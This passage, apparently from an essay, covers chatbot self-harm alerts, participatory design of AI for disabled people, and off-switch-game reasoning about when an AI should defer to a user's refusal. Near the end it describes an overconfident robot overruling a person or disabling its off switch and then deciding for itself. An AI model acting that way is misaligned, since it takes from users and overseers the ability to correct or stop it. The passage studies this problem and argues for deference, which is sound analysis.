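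Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies, most of which used medical records. The algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who went on to self-harm or die by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly classed 91% to 95% of the others as low risk (specificity). The researchers estimated that 0.1% of a typical algorithm's warnings would be correct if it tried to predict suicide within a year in the general population, and 66% if it tried to predict further self-harm among people leaving hospital after self-harm. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

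This does not mean that nearly everyone a chatbot flags is fine. Someone who tells a chatbot that she intends to die gives much more direct evidence than a medical record does. An alert can also help someone in serious distress who would never have harmed herself. In the invented example, the detector sends about 55 wrong alerts for every correct one. That may be tolerable if an alert only shows the person a helpline number, but much less so if it sends police to her door.

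### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

The case for alerts has become stronger since people began confiding in chatbots. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided in ChatGPT for months, but her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how bad things were. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR calculates that this would be over 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

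OpenAI started sending parents self-harm alerts in September 2025. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it accepted that some alarms would be false but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. In May 2026 it added an optional alert feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Trained staff review the conversation before either type of alert is sent, and the alert does not include a transcript. These alerts differ from Radar's mainly in who agrees to them and who receives them.

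| System | Who receives the alert | Who agrees beforehand | How the person watched can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Any follower who signed up | The follower | Message the charity |
| ChatGPT parent alerts | The linked parent or guardian | The parent and the teenager | Unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | One adult chosen by the user | The user and the contact | Remove the contact at any time |

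Trusted Contact addresses most of the objections to Radar. The user chooses someone she trusts, so a stalker can't sign up to watch her. ChatGPT also tells her that it may notify this person and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself.

A teenager has less control. Her consent to link the accounts may mean little if her parents insist on it. She can unlink them, but her parents will find out. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked and stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. The alerts have since expanded to cover possible eating disorders and accounts that OpenAI deactivates over violence. A teenager who agreed to the link because of suicide alerts may not have expected this.

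Since early 2026, Meta's Instagram has alerted supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (Meta, 2026) says that the company notified both parents and teenagers before the alerts began. In July, Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, with staff checking each flagged chat. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, according to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026). In November, Google appeared to be building similar alerts for its Gemini chatbot, according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026).

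The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up by the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after seeing harmful content online, criticized the Instagram alerts most sharply. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, said that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the alerts would leave parents panicked and unprepared. He wanted Meta instead to stop recommending harmful content to vulnerable young people. Meta disputes the foundation's research on those recommendations. *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content* (Otieno, 2026) quotes Burrows, another suicide-prevention charity and an academic, but no teenagers.

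Having staff check the alerts should reduce false alarms, but it can make the complaint about surveillance worse, because a stranger then reads a private conversation. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* reports a survey about scanning Facebook posts for depression. Respondents were less comfortable with a person analysing their posts than with a computer, and they did not agree that the benefits outweighed the risk to privacy.

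### Whether alerts help people or silence them

There is little direct evidence on whether alerts prevent deaths. Radar ran too briefly to provide any, and OpenAI and Meta announced their alerts without reporting outcomes for the people concerned. Meta says it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year over posts on Facebook and Instagram, but this figure does not measure how many people the referrals helped.

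The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial that asked adolescents in hospital because of suicide risk to nominate adults to support them afterwards. The adults received some training, and staff checked in with them weekly for three months. SPRC's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, a summary from an American suicide-prevention centre, reports that 2 adolescents in this group died over the next 11 to 14 years, compared with 13 in a group of similar size that received only the usual treatment. It cautions that so few deaths make it very difficult to draw conclusions. These adults were also trained and supported, whereas a parent who gets an alert from an app may have only a web page to consult. Still, the trial shows that suicidal teenagers can choose their own supporters. Chatbot companies could let a teenager nominate an aunt or a teacher, which would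 help if her parents are part of the problem.

Evidence on whether monitoring makes people hide their distress is just as limited. In *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media*, a study about tracking the side effects of medicines rather than suicide risk, one participant said they would not have used social media had they known that researchers were reading their posts. A 2012 trial by King and colleagues, described in *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions*, tested the idea more directly. The researchers expected young people in emergency departments to report fewer risk factors for suicide if they knew that staff would follow up in person, but found no clear difference in reported suicidal thoughts. This counts against a large deterrent effect, at least when trained staff respond, but a teenager may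 be more afraid of her father finding out than of talking to a nurse.

The possibility of deterrence matters because it means the detector could cause deaths as well as reduce privacy. If 1 in 90 correct alerts in the invented example prevents a death, the detector saves one life among the 100,000 people watched. That benefit would disappear if just one of the 100 people at risk died because fear of being watched had cut her off from the friends who were keeping her alive. Radar's critics made a claim of this kind, and their experience of those online friendships gave them evidence that the charity lacked.

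Some people who have attempted suicide would accept monitoring. Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, interviewed 62 Americans who had attempted suicide and had recently been in hospital. Of the 59 who answered, 40 (68%) would accept the use of their search data for prevention if the response was gentle, such as connecting them with a friend or counsellor. They worried about accuracy, privacy and heavy-handed intervention. Another 37 eligible people did not take part, and 15 of the 62 who did were unwilling to share their search history, so acceptance in general is probably lower than 68%. The result suggests that many would agree to some form of detection if they had a say in what it led to.

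### How much a refusal should count when a life is at stake

The people who rejected Radar were refusing ongoing monitoring by any follower, so Samaritans could accept their refusal without abandoning anyone it knew to be in danger. A refusal is harder to respect when someone tells a chatbot that she is about to end her life and asks it to tell nobody. The danger is far more likely to be real, and death cannot be undone. Her wish for secrecy may also come from the crisis, and she might not hold it a month later. But she may also have good reason for it, such as an earlier police visit that made things worse.

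Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk, and its announcement does not make the person's consent a condition. The strongest case for such a system covers only people in clear and immediate danger, not the much larger number whom a detector flags because they sound unhappy.

One way to avoid overriding a refusal is to ask people before a crisis. OpenAI's Trusted Contact does this, but a user can remove her contact at any time, so a decision she makes in a crisis can undo the one she made when she was well. OpenAI could offer a delay before the removal takes effect. Some users would welcome this protection from their own later judgement, but it would endanger a user whose contact had become abusive.

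An optional feature will also miss many of the people who most want to hide their distress. Rottenberg died before Trusted Contact existed, and nobody can know whether she would have used it. Asking every adult user to name a contact or decline would probably enrol more people than leaving the option in a settings menu. Some of those who declined would later be in danger, and the company would have to choose between recommending a crisis line, as ChatGPT already does, and calling emergency services without their consent.

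## What participatory design changes and what it leaves alone

The National Association of the Deaf, the British Deaf Association and critics of autism robots have complained that outside experts made the important decisions without them. Participatory design is the usual remedy, but it tends to give the people affected much more influence over how a system looks and behaves than over what it is for.

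### The union projects and Arnstein's ladder

Participatory design comes from Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted a say in the computers that employers were bringing into workplaces. Bauhaus Dessau dates an early project by the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union to 1971–73. Swedish and Danish projects followed, and around 1980 the Nordic graphic workers' unions started another, called UTOPIA, as Sjögren and Sundblad recount in *Co-operative Design*. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, traces this work to a commitment to industrial democracy, so its founders cared about who ran the workplace as well as the quality of the software.

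The workers also had power outside the design workshop. *Bringing Design to Software* describes a national codetermination agreement that gave unions the right to take part in decisions about designing and introducing new technology. An employer who ignored the unions' advice would have to face them at the next wage negotiation. A deaf volunteer who tests a university's app has no such agreement protecting her, and if the researchers ignore her, she can do little except stop helping.

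In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser, ranked eight ways of involving poor residents in urban programmes by how much power the residents gained over the result.

| Rungs | Arnstein's names for them | What happens to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Manipulation, therapy | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| 3–5 | Informing, consultation, placation | They may hear, speak and advise, but officials decide |
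| 6–8 | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | They negotiate, hold most of the seats or run the programme |

Arnstein called the middle group tokenism. Google's advisory committee for SL2T would probably sit on the fifth rung, because it can influence priorities but has no announced power to block a release.

Her examples also show that a low rung can change a goal. In Denver, local shopkeepers were overcharging residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners and residents agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, and the planners could have ignored the residents.

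Consultation can also mislead the people who run it. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

### Which decisions are open

The ladder measures how much power people have, but a designer can give them complete control of one decision and none of another. For an AI system, it helps to ask separately how much control people have over the interface, the data, how the system is scored, its goal, and whether to build it at all.

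In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. The table lists their counts alongside decisions that people who stutter might want to make about captioning software.

| Decision | Example from captioning | Projects where participants had a say |
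|---|---|---|
| Interface | Where to put the switch for verbatim captions | 80 of 80 |
| Data | Who labels a repeated sound, and as what | Not counted separately |
| Model and scoring | Whether the software loses points for keeping repetitions | 8 of 80 |
| Goal | Whether captions should record speech or tidy it | 8 of 80 |
| Whether to use AI | Whether to pay a human captioner instead | 0 of 80 |

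The zero is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers about designing AI, and a team whose participants persuaded it not to use AI might never have written one. The two figures of 8 are more informative, because the search didn't exclude projects that let participants choose the goal or the scoring.

Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only 3 kept community members involved from start to finish. Tang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI for disabled people, who often supply training data or comment on a finished product but have little influence over how developers interpret and use the data.

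### How a food charity's stakeholders set the weights

One project let participants shape much more than the interface. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose the destinations by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer, but it might mean longer drives for volunteers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let the people involved decide how an algorithm should make that trade-off.

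They recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, its volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. The process had four steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed on eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of the last donation, and chose who should get the food.
2. Software worked out what weight on each factor best explained those choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and those who finished the study picked whichever version represented them better.
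3. For every new donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients. A recipient earned points for each place it held above the bottom of a ranking, a method called the Borda rule.
4. The algorithm added up the points and showed the top 12 recipients to a member of staff, who made the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the voting power, compared with 3% for each of the eight people from recipient organisations. Almost everyone thought staff should have the most say because they knew the whole operation.

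Lee and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one organisation gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median trip also fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the feared conflict between fairness and driving time did not appear.

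This is a good result for the algorithm, but weaker evidence for participation. The study compared the algorithm with busy dispatchers, and a few engineers working alone might have written a rule that did just as well. Choosing recipients at random would have produced an even lower index of 32. The test was also a simulation, and as of 2019 the charity had not yet used the system for real deliveries.

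The interviews are better evidence of what participation itself did. Every participant said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. Staff discovered that volunteers minded long drives less than expected. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and income. She had learned something true about how the charity made decisions, so her reaction shouldn't be counted as a failure.

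How people were asked also affected their answers. When one staff member wrote her rule by hand, she favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was more practical. Another participant chose his handwritten rule because he thought policy should follow principles, even though it predicted his own answers less well than the other model did (76% against 90%). A service that asked parents and Deaf adults how to weigh speech against signing would face the same problem, since the same person might give different weights when answering a general question than when judging particular cases.

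The people who ate the food had no vote, and staff from the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. Lee and colleagues explained that these people knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity did not have their contact details. Relying on staff may have been reasonable for a question about delivery routes, but it excluded the intended beneficiaries from a project with unusually generous participation.

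Everyone at 412 Food Rescue already agreed that hungry people should get the food, so their disagreement could be reduced to weights. *WeBuildAI* offers less to people who reject all the options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes this objection about San Francisco, where families ranked schools and an algorithm assigned the places. The ranking expressed families' needs only crudely, though it looked democratic, and families found it hard to intervene when the system went wrong. The paper proposes that families also deliberate about the priorities built into the algorithm.

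### Communication aids and job applications

Some recent disability research tries to give users a say in choosing the metric. People who cannot rely on speech may use a device that speaks text they compose, sometimes by moving their eyes or pressing a single switch. Conversation runs at over 150 words a minute, but some users of these devices produce about two. Language models could make them much faster by predicting whole sentences, so developers naturally measure words per minute.

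*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring speed leaves out much of what users care about, including effort, control over the message and whether the voice feels like their own. A tired user may accept a suggested sentence that is only roughly what she meant because correcting it would take another minute. The software would record a fast, successful prediction. The paper suggests having users look back through their messages and rate each one for accuracy and for how much control they had kept. It also calls for users to help decide what to measure. The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't report a trial of these methods.

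For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers in the summer of 2024. Several used AI against employers' screening software, for example by asking ChatGPT which keywords a filter would look for. Others avoided AI tools, a choice the researchers call "strategic refusal".

One participant gave a clear argument for refusing to use AI to apply for jobs. They did not want employers to use it to screen them, and hoped to set an example. They feared that software would reject anyone who said they could not drive, when a human recruiter might still offer an interview. The other participants quoted on this point are less clear cases. One had simply not found AI useful yet. Another had got a job through interviews and a relative's help, and was astonished by how well AI worked the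 one time they tried it. Principled refusal exists, but the study gives little evidence of how common it is.

Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that some blind people may be rejecting tools that never worked properly with a screen reader. They advise employers to treat opt-outs and abandoned applications as signs of an accessibility fault. Employers who did so would find many real faults, but they would also misread people who objected to AI screening altogether. Making the software easier to use for these people would treat a dispute about goals as one about means. Employers could avoid this by asking people why they opted out and offering a human review to anyone who wanted one.

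Nobody has good evidence on whether participation produces systems that serve people better. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites *WeBuildAI* and one other project as signs that participation can align a system with local values, but describes comparisons between participatory and non-participatory systems as something researchers could do. To make a useful comparison, researchers could build two versions of a tool on the same budget, one with the intended beneficiaries and one without, and let other members of the group use both without knowing which was which. This would only test how well each version met a shared goal. To find out whether participation changes goals, researchers would have to record what each team planned before it met the participants and what it did afterwards, including the projects it dropped.

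### Complaints about participation

Taking part takes time. Arnstein quoted a woman who had lost patience with surveys: "the surveyer gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done that day." Researchers now often pay participants. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour and Imteyaz and colleagues $30. Payment compensates people for their time, but it doesn't give them a share in what the researchers or a company later earn from their ideas. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation that changes nothing also wears people out. A small group such as deaf signers will receive the same requests repeatedly.

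A second complaint is that organisations use participation as publicity. Arnstein described citizens' committees that existed mainly so that officials could point to them. An industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and gave the usual defence that this was still better than nothing. It often is, since two hours with a blind tester can reveal that a checkout button has no label. But Delgado and colleagues reply that token participation can be worse than none if it exploits people or replaces something more serious. For example, a hospital might check a signing avatar less carefully because the seller had advertised it as designed with the deaf community.

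Participants also tend to arrive after someone else has chosen the goal, as happened with the Stanford glasses. The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed explained this more than they defended it. Managers set targets, grants ran out and academics needed to publish, so often the only question open to discussion was how to use AI. A team also needs some idea of what it wants to do before it can invite anyone. Funders could relax these constraints by paying for a few months of work with a deaf organisation before anyone has to name a product, and by letting the team and the organisation spend the main grant on something other than software.

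The hardest complaint to answer is that the wrong people take part. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, teachers stood in for children and actors stood in for patients. One researcher admitted that the project had left out the people it hoped to benefit. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a more serious case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since 2016 to score the risk of child maltreatment in families reported to a hotline. According to the official record, the county gathered feedback from "external stakeholders", but those named are staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Researchers later recorded what affected families thought, but the families' concerns do not appear in the official documents, even as something the county considered and rejected.

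Stand-ins are sometimes unavoidable, because babies cannot take part in a workshop and some people with profound autism can do so only through someone who knows them well. When a team uses stand-ins, it can at least state who spoke for whom.

### Deciding not to build

If participants can choose the goal, they may conclude that nobody should build the system. Few projects allow for that conclusion, so refusal often comes late. Lee and colleagues mention software meant to set school start times in Boston and reduce racial disparities. After the software was designed, the community objected that it ignored other things that mattered to them, so the city never adopted it.

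In their 2011 paper *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman argued that researchers should treat a decision not to build as a legitimate result. They suggested asking whether a low-tech approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the problem it addressed, and whether it solved the real problem or only a version that a computer could handle.

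Samaritans Radar did badly on the second of these questions. The Stanford glasses did badly on the third, since a computer can classify an expression more easily than it can help a child make friends. If a deaf pupil is isolated in a hearing school, the first question points towards teaching her classmates to sign, though that takes years and needs funding.

Baumer and Silberman were not opposed to technology in general. Silberman helped create Turkopticon, which lets people who do small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the employers who post them. *Power to the People?* (2022) cites Turkopticon as a tool that helps low-paid workers support one another. The same paper points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. A researcher who wants to count it that way has to find out why people stayed away, since some will just have been busy.

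In 2019 the disabled designer Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" for a well-meant, elegant and useless solution to a problem that disabled people did not know they had. Signing gloves and stair-climbing wheelchairs are common examples. Jackson objects partly because a student who designs such a wheelchair wins a prize and flattering press coverage, while the lack of a ramp goes unreported.

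The term helps identify a pattern, but people can also use it to end an argument too early. Whether a device is useless depends on who is asked and when. A wheelchair user whose office has no ramp might be glad of a chair that climbs stairs, even if she would rather have the ramp. Some signers told Tran and colleagues that they would be comfortable wearing gloves. If a few workshop participants refuse a device, many other people could be deprived of something they wanted without ever knowing it. So a decision not to build is easier to defend when the project asked widely, published its reasons and left others free to try.

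### Te Hiku Media and community ownership

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand owned by local Māori tribes, reached the top of Arnstein's ladder by starting its own project rather than being invited into someone else's. It had decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, including elders who had grown up with the language, and it wanted software to transcribe the recordings so that learners could search and use them.

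In 2018 the broadcaster Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud for a competition. About 2,500 people signed up, and in ten days they recorded more than 300 hours of speech, enough to train a working speech recogniser. Many of them probably helped because they knew the broadcaster and shared its aim of keeping alive a language that schools had once punished children for speaking. Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian for the community. Its licence allows others to use them only in ways that benefit Māori, and it has declined to hand them to outside technology companies.

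The community's own organisation had set the project's goal, so there was little need to consult anyone about it. Ownership also settled who would profit, which was the main question about control. The British Deaf Association wants something similar for British Sign Language, and the idea has begun to influence research on assistive technology. Jang and colleagues take their term "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements and Indigenous rules on data, such as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

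However, Te Hiku already had an archive, an audience, technical staff and public funding, which many groups lack. Its licence also covers only its own recordings. The training data for OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, included well over a thousand hours of te reo Māori from the web. People at Te Hiku objected strongly, but their licence gave them no way to stop it. Deaf people who post signed videos online are in the same position. A community that owns a good dataset can decide what its own system is for, but it would need legal backing to control other people's systems.

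### Who may speak for a group

Disabled people have a right in international law to take part in decisions about them. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children, through their representative organisations. The duty covers laws and policies that implement the convention, and other decisions on issues relating to disabled people.

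In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the convention explained the duty in its General Comment No. 7. It said states should give organisations *of* disabled people priority over organisations *for* them. Disabled people must lead, direct and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of its members. The second kind includes charities that provide services or campaign on disabled people's behalf. The committee also recognises organisations made up of relatives of, for instance, disabled children or people with intellectual disabilities, but says their role is to help those people have a voice of their own.

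The committee wants states to consult early and to explain afterwards how they took people's views into account. It suggests that if a state skips the consultation, legal remedies should be available, including delaying or annulling the decision. This would make consultation much harder to fake. But the state still makes the decision, so in Arnstein's terms the organisation has a guaranteed right to advise but no veto.

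The duty also binds only states, so Google and Regeneron can ignore it unless a national law imposes it on them. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but has never ratified it, so the FDA had no duty under it to consult Deaf organisations about Otarmeni. Britain has ratified it, so a British council that wants to buy a signing avatar has good reason to ask Deaf organisations first. However, British courts do not usually enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law.

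General Comment No. 7 gives little help when two representative organisations disagree. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on cochlear implants. An association of signing Deaf people may want the money for sign-language teaching, while a federation of hard of hearing people complains that too few people have implants. If disabled people lead both, the government must consult both, but it has no rule for choosing between them. Counting members would favour the larger group, probably people who lost some hearing late in life and have no stake in whether signing schools survive. It would make more sense to ask which organisation's members each decision affects.

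Many people also belong to no organisation or disagree with their own, like the deaf people who privately told De Meulder that they would welcome AI in place of interpreters. The convention protects them too, since its first principle includes the freedom to make one's own choices. An association can therefore advise a government on which services to fund, but it has no authority to forbid a deaf woman to use a translation app.

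The two rights are harder to reconcile when a public decision determines what individuals can choose. If a health service declines to pay for gene therapy because a Deaf association objects, most families will be unable to get it. If it pays despite the objection, the association will have been heard but overruled.

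## How an AI system can treat a refusal, and how a divided group's goal can be set

A health service that overrules an objection can at least explain its decision to the people who objected. An AI system may be refused in the middle of a task, with no official present, so its developer has to decide beforehand how much a refusal should count.

Suppose a writing assistant is about to soften an autistic employee's email to her manager. The change might save her trouble, or it might ruin a message she meant to be blunt. If the assistant asks first and she says no, it could treat her answer as evidence about what is good for her or as a final decision.

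### What a machine can learn from a "no"

The idea of treating a refusal as evidence comes from assistance games. These are mathematical models in which a machine tries to do what is best by a person's own values, without knowing exactly what those values are, and has to infer them from what she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options:

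1. It acts at once, which is worth *U* to the person. *U* may be negative.
2. It proposes the action and waits, and she either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

If she always answers correctly, waiting is never worse for her than the other options, because she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives both possibilities some probability. Her answer is useful to the robot because it depends on *U*. Lightning could also stop the robot, but it would stop good actions as readily as bad ones, so the robot would have no reason to stay exposed to it.

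A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from her. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance that she will wrongly stop it is a reason to act without asking her.

The email example illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose softening the email is worth +10 to the employee with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether softening it is good or bad.

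- Softening without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Leaving the email alone: 0
- Asking and doing as she says: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Asking is better than acting if 8 − 12*e* is more than 4, which means *e* must be below one third. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking has an expected value of 6.8. Her "no" then raises the probability that the change would harm her from 20% to about 69%, so the assistant should clearly leave the email alone. If she is wrong one time in three, a "no" raises that probability only to 33%, and overriding her has an expected value of zero.

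The limit on *e* depends heavily on how confident the assistant is. If it is 95% sure that softening is good, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so asking wins only while *e* is below about 9.5%. An assistant following this calculation would now overrule the same employee, who is still wrong one time in ten. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger, that a robot too sure of what a person wants has less incentive to defer to someone it knows to be irrational.

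A developer could guard against this by making the machine less confident, but an assistant unsure about everything would ask the employee to approve even trivial edits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less good for its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Who estimates the error rate

Someone who dismisses a refusal as an adaptive preference is in effect claiming that *e* is high, but only for one kind of error, turning down help that would have been good. Suppose the employee sometimes makes that mistake but never accepts a harmful change. Asking is then worth 8 − 8*e*, which is better than acting as long as she rejects fewer than half of the good changes. A critic who wants to overrule her on this ground must therefore show that *e* is above one-half, not just above the one-third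 limit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability", because the toddler's problem is a limited capacity to reason. That is right, but the formula lets a developer ignore this distinction. If the developer enters 0.4 as the error rate for deaf adults, the formula gives 3.2 for asking and 4 for acting, so the machine overrides them.

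Developers usually make the estimate, and their reasoning can easily be circular. Suppose they believe that softening is good 80% of the time, and the employee refuses it every time. They could calculate that she is wrong in 80% of cases and stop listening to her, so her objections would count for less the more consistently she made them. But she may reject the goal of sounding like her colleagues, in which case the developers need to correct their 80% figure.

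The kind of evidence Barnes asks for before anyone dismisses a preference as adaptive would break this circle. The developer could explain the likely results of each version of the email and see whether her answer changes, or let her try the softened version for a week and then choose again. Researchers with no stake in the product, including autistic ones, would be more credible judges than the company selling it. These tests work for emails because she can go back to her old style, but they are little use for surgery on a baby. For someone in a suicidal crisis, a different answer a month later would be some evidence that *e* had been temporarily high.

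The baby's case raises another difficulty, because the game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the addition of a second person to later work. When a mother refuses a treatment for her daughter, her refusal is evidence of her own values and her beliefs about the child, and only indirectly of what is good for the child. Her error rate therefore includes the chance that she misjudges what is good for her daughter.

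There is also a moral objection to the whole approach. A Deaf adult may refuse an operation even if she is wrong about what would be good for her, but in the game her refusal matters only for the information it carries. A machine that could predict her answer from her messages would have less reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself. A developer who thinks people have a right to refuse has to add that right as a separate rule, under which a "no" about a person's own affairs is final whatever *e* is.

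### What developers' guidelines say about paternalism

The published guidelines for two leading families of AI models come close to such a rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version, which is based on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

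*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, for example that she might regret an angry email. But it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. This rules out a shortcut that the off-switch game allows. OpenAI (2025) had already made as many of its instructions as possible easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

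*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks Anthropic's Claude models to respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug her way. It should also give weight to her long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic.

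Both companies want a model to advise and then defer, at least on the user's own affairs. Their models do not always behave this way, as Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Deaf parents who want help writing to a surgeon to decline an implant for their child would be a difficult case, because the decision is theirs but most of the consequences fall on the child.

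The larger gap is that these protections are mainly for users, and the intended beneficiary is often someone else. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions the model should give weight to from third parties, whose interests it should consider. If a therapist asks for eye-contact drills for an eight-year-old boy, the boy is a third party. The model may never learn that he hates the drills. If the therapist mentions it, his dislike counts as evidence about his interests, but he cannot stop the work. OpenAI's value of "care" includes attention to the circumstances of people affected, which leaves him in much the same position. A company selling such a product to schools could give the boy a stop button that the therapist cannot disable.

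Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticises Anthropic's constitution for making the autonomous individual the basic unit of moral concern, a choice it associates with rich Western democracies. The National Association of the Deaf could make the same complaint, since its argument against gene therapy concerns the survival of a minority. But a chatbot that put the association's view ahead of a deaf user's own would treat her as a representative of a group she may disagree with. The criticism is stronger when a decision changes what everyone in the group can have.

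### When 70 people gain and 30 lose

Suppose a city with 100 deaf residents is considering software to translate sign language at its public offices. Seventy residents would each gain 1 unit of benefit from using it, because they dislike booking interpreters. The other 30 would each lose 3 units if they had to use it, perhaps because they sign in a way the software handles badly.

If the city replaces its interpreters with the software, the average effect is (70 × 1 − 30 × 3) / 100, or −0.2. If it offers the software and keeps the interpreters, the 30 can ignore the software and the average is +0.7. But if the software becomes so popular that the city stops paying for interpreters, the 30 lose 3 each and the average falls back to −0.2, even though nobody voted to make the software compulsory.

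The average gives poor warning of this. If the chance that the city withdraws the interpreters is *q*, the expected average is 0.7 − 0.9*q*, which stays positive until *q* reaches 78%. At even odds it is +0.25, so an official who looked only at the average would go ahead, even though each of the 30 could expect to lose 1.5.

The table compares six ways of deciding. The figure for a scope limit assumes that 60% of the software's benefit comes from short, simple errands.

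| Procedure | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging gains and losses | Rejects replacement (−0.2), accepts voluntary use (+0.7) | Many small gains can outweigh a few people's heavy losses |
| Majority vote on replacement | Passes by 70 to 30, average −0.2 | Ignores how much each person gains or loses |
| Individual choice | +0.7, or −0.2 if the interpreters go | Cannot protect a service that people share |
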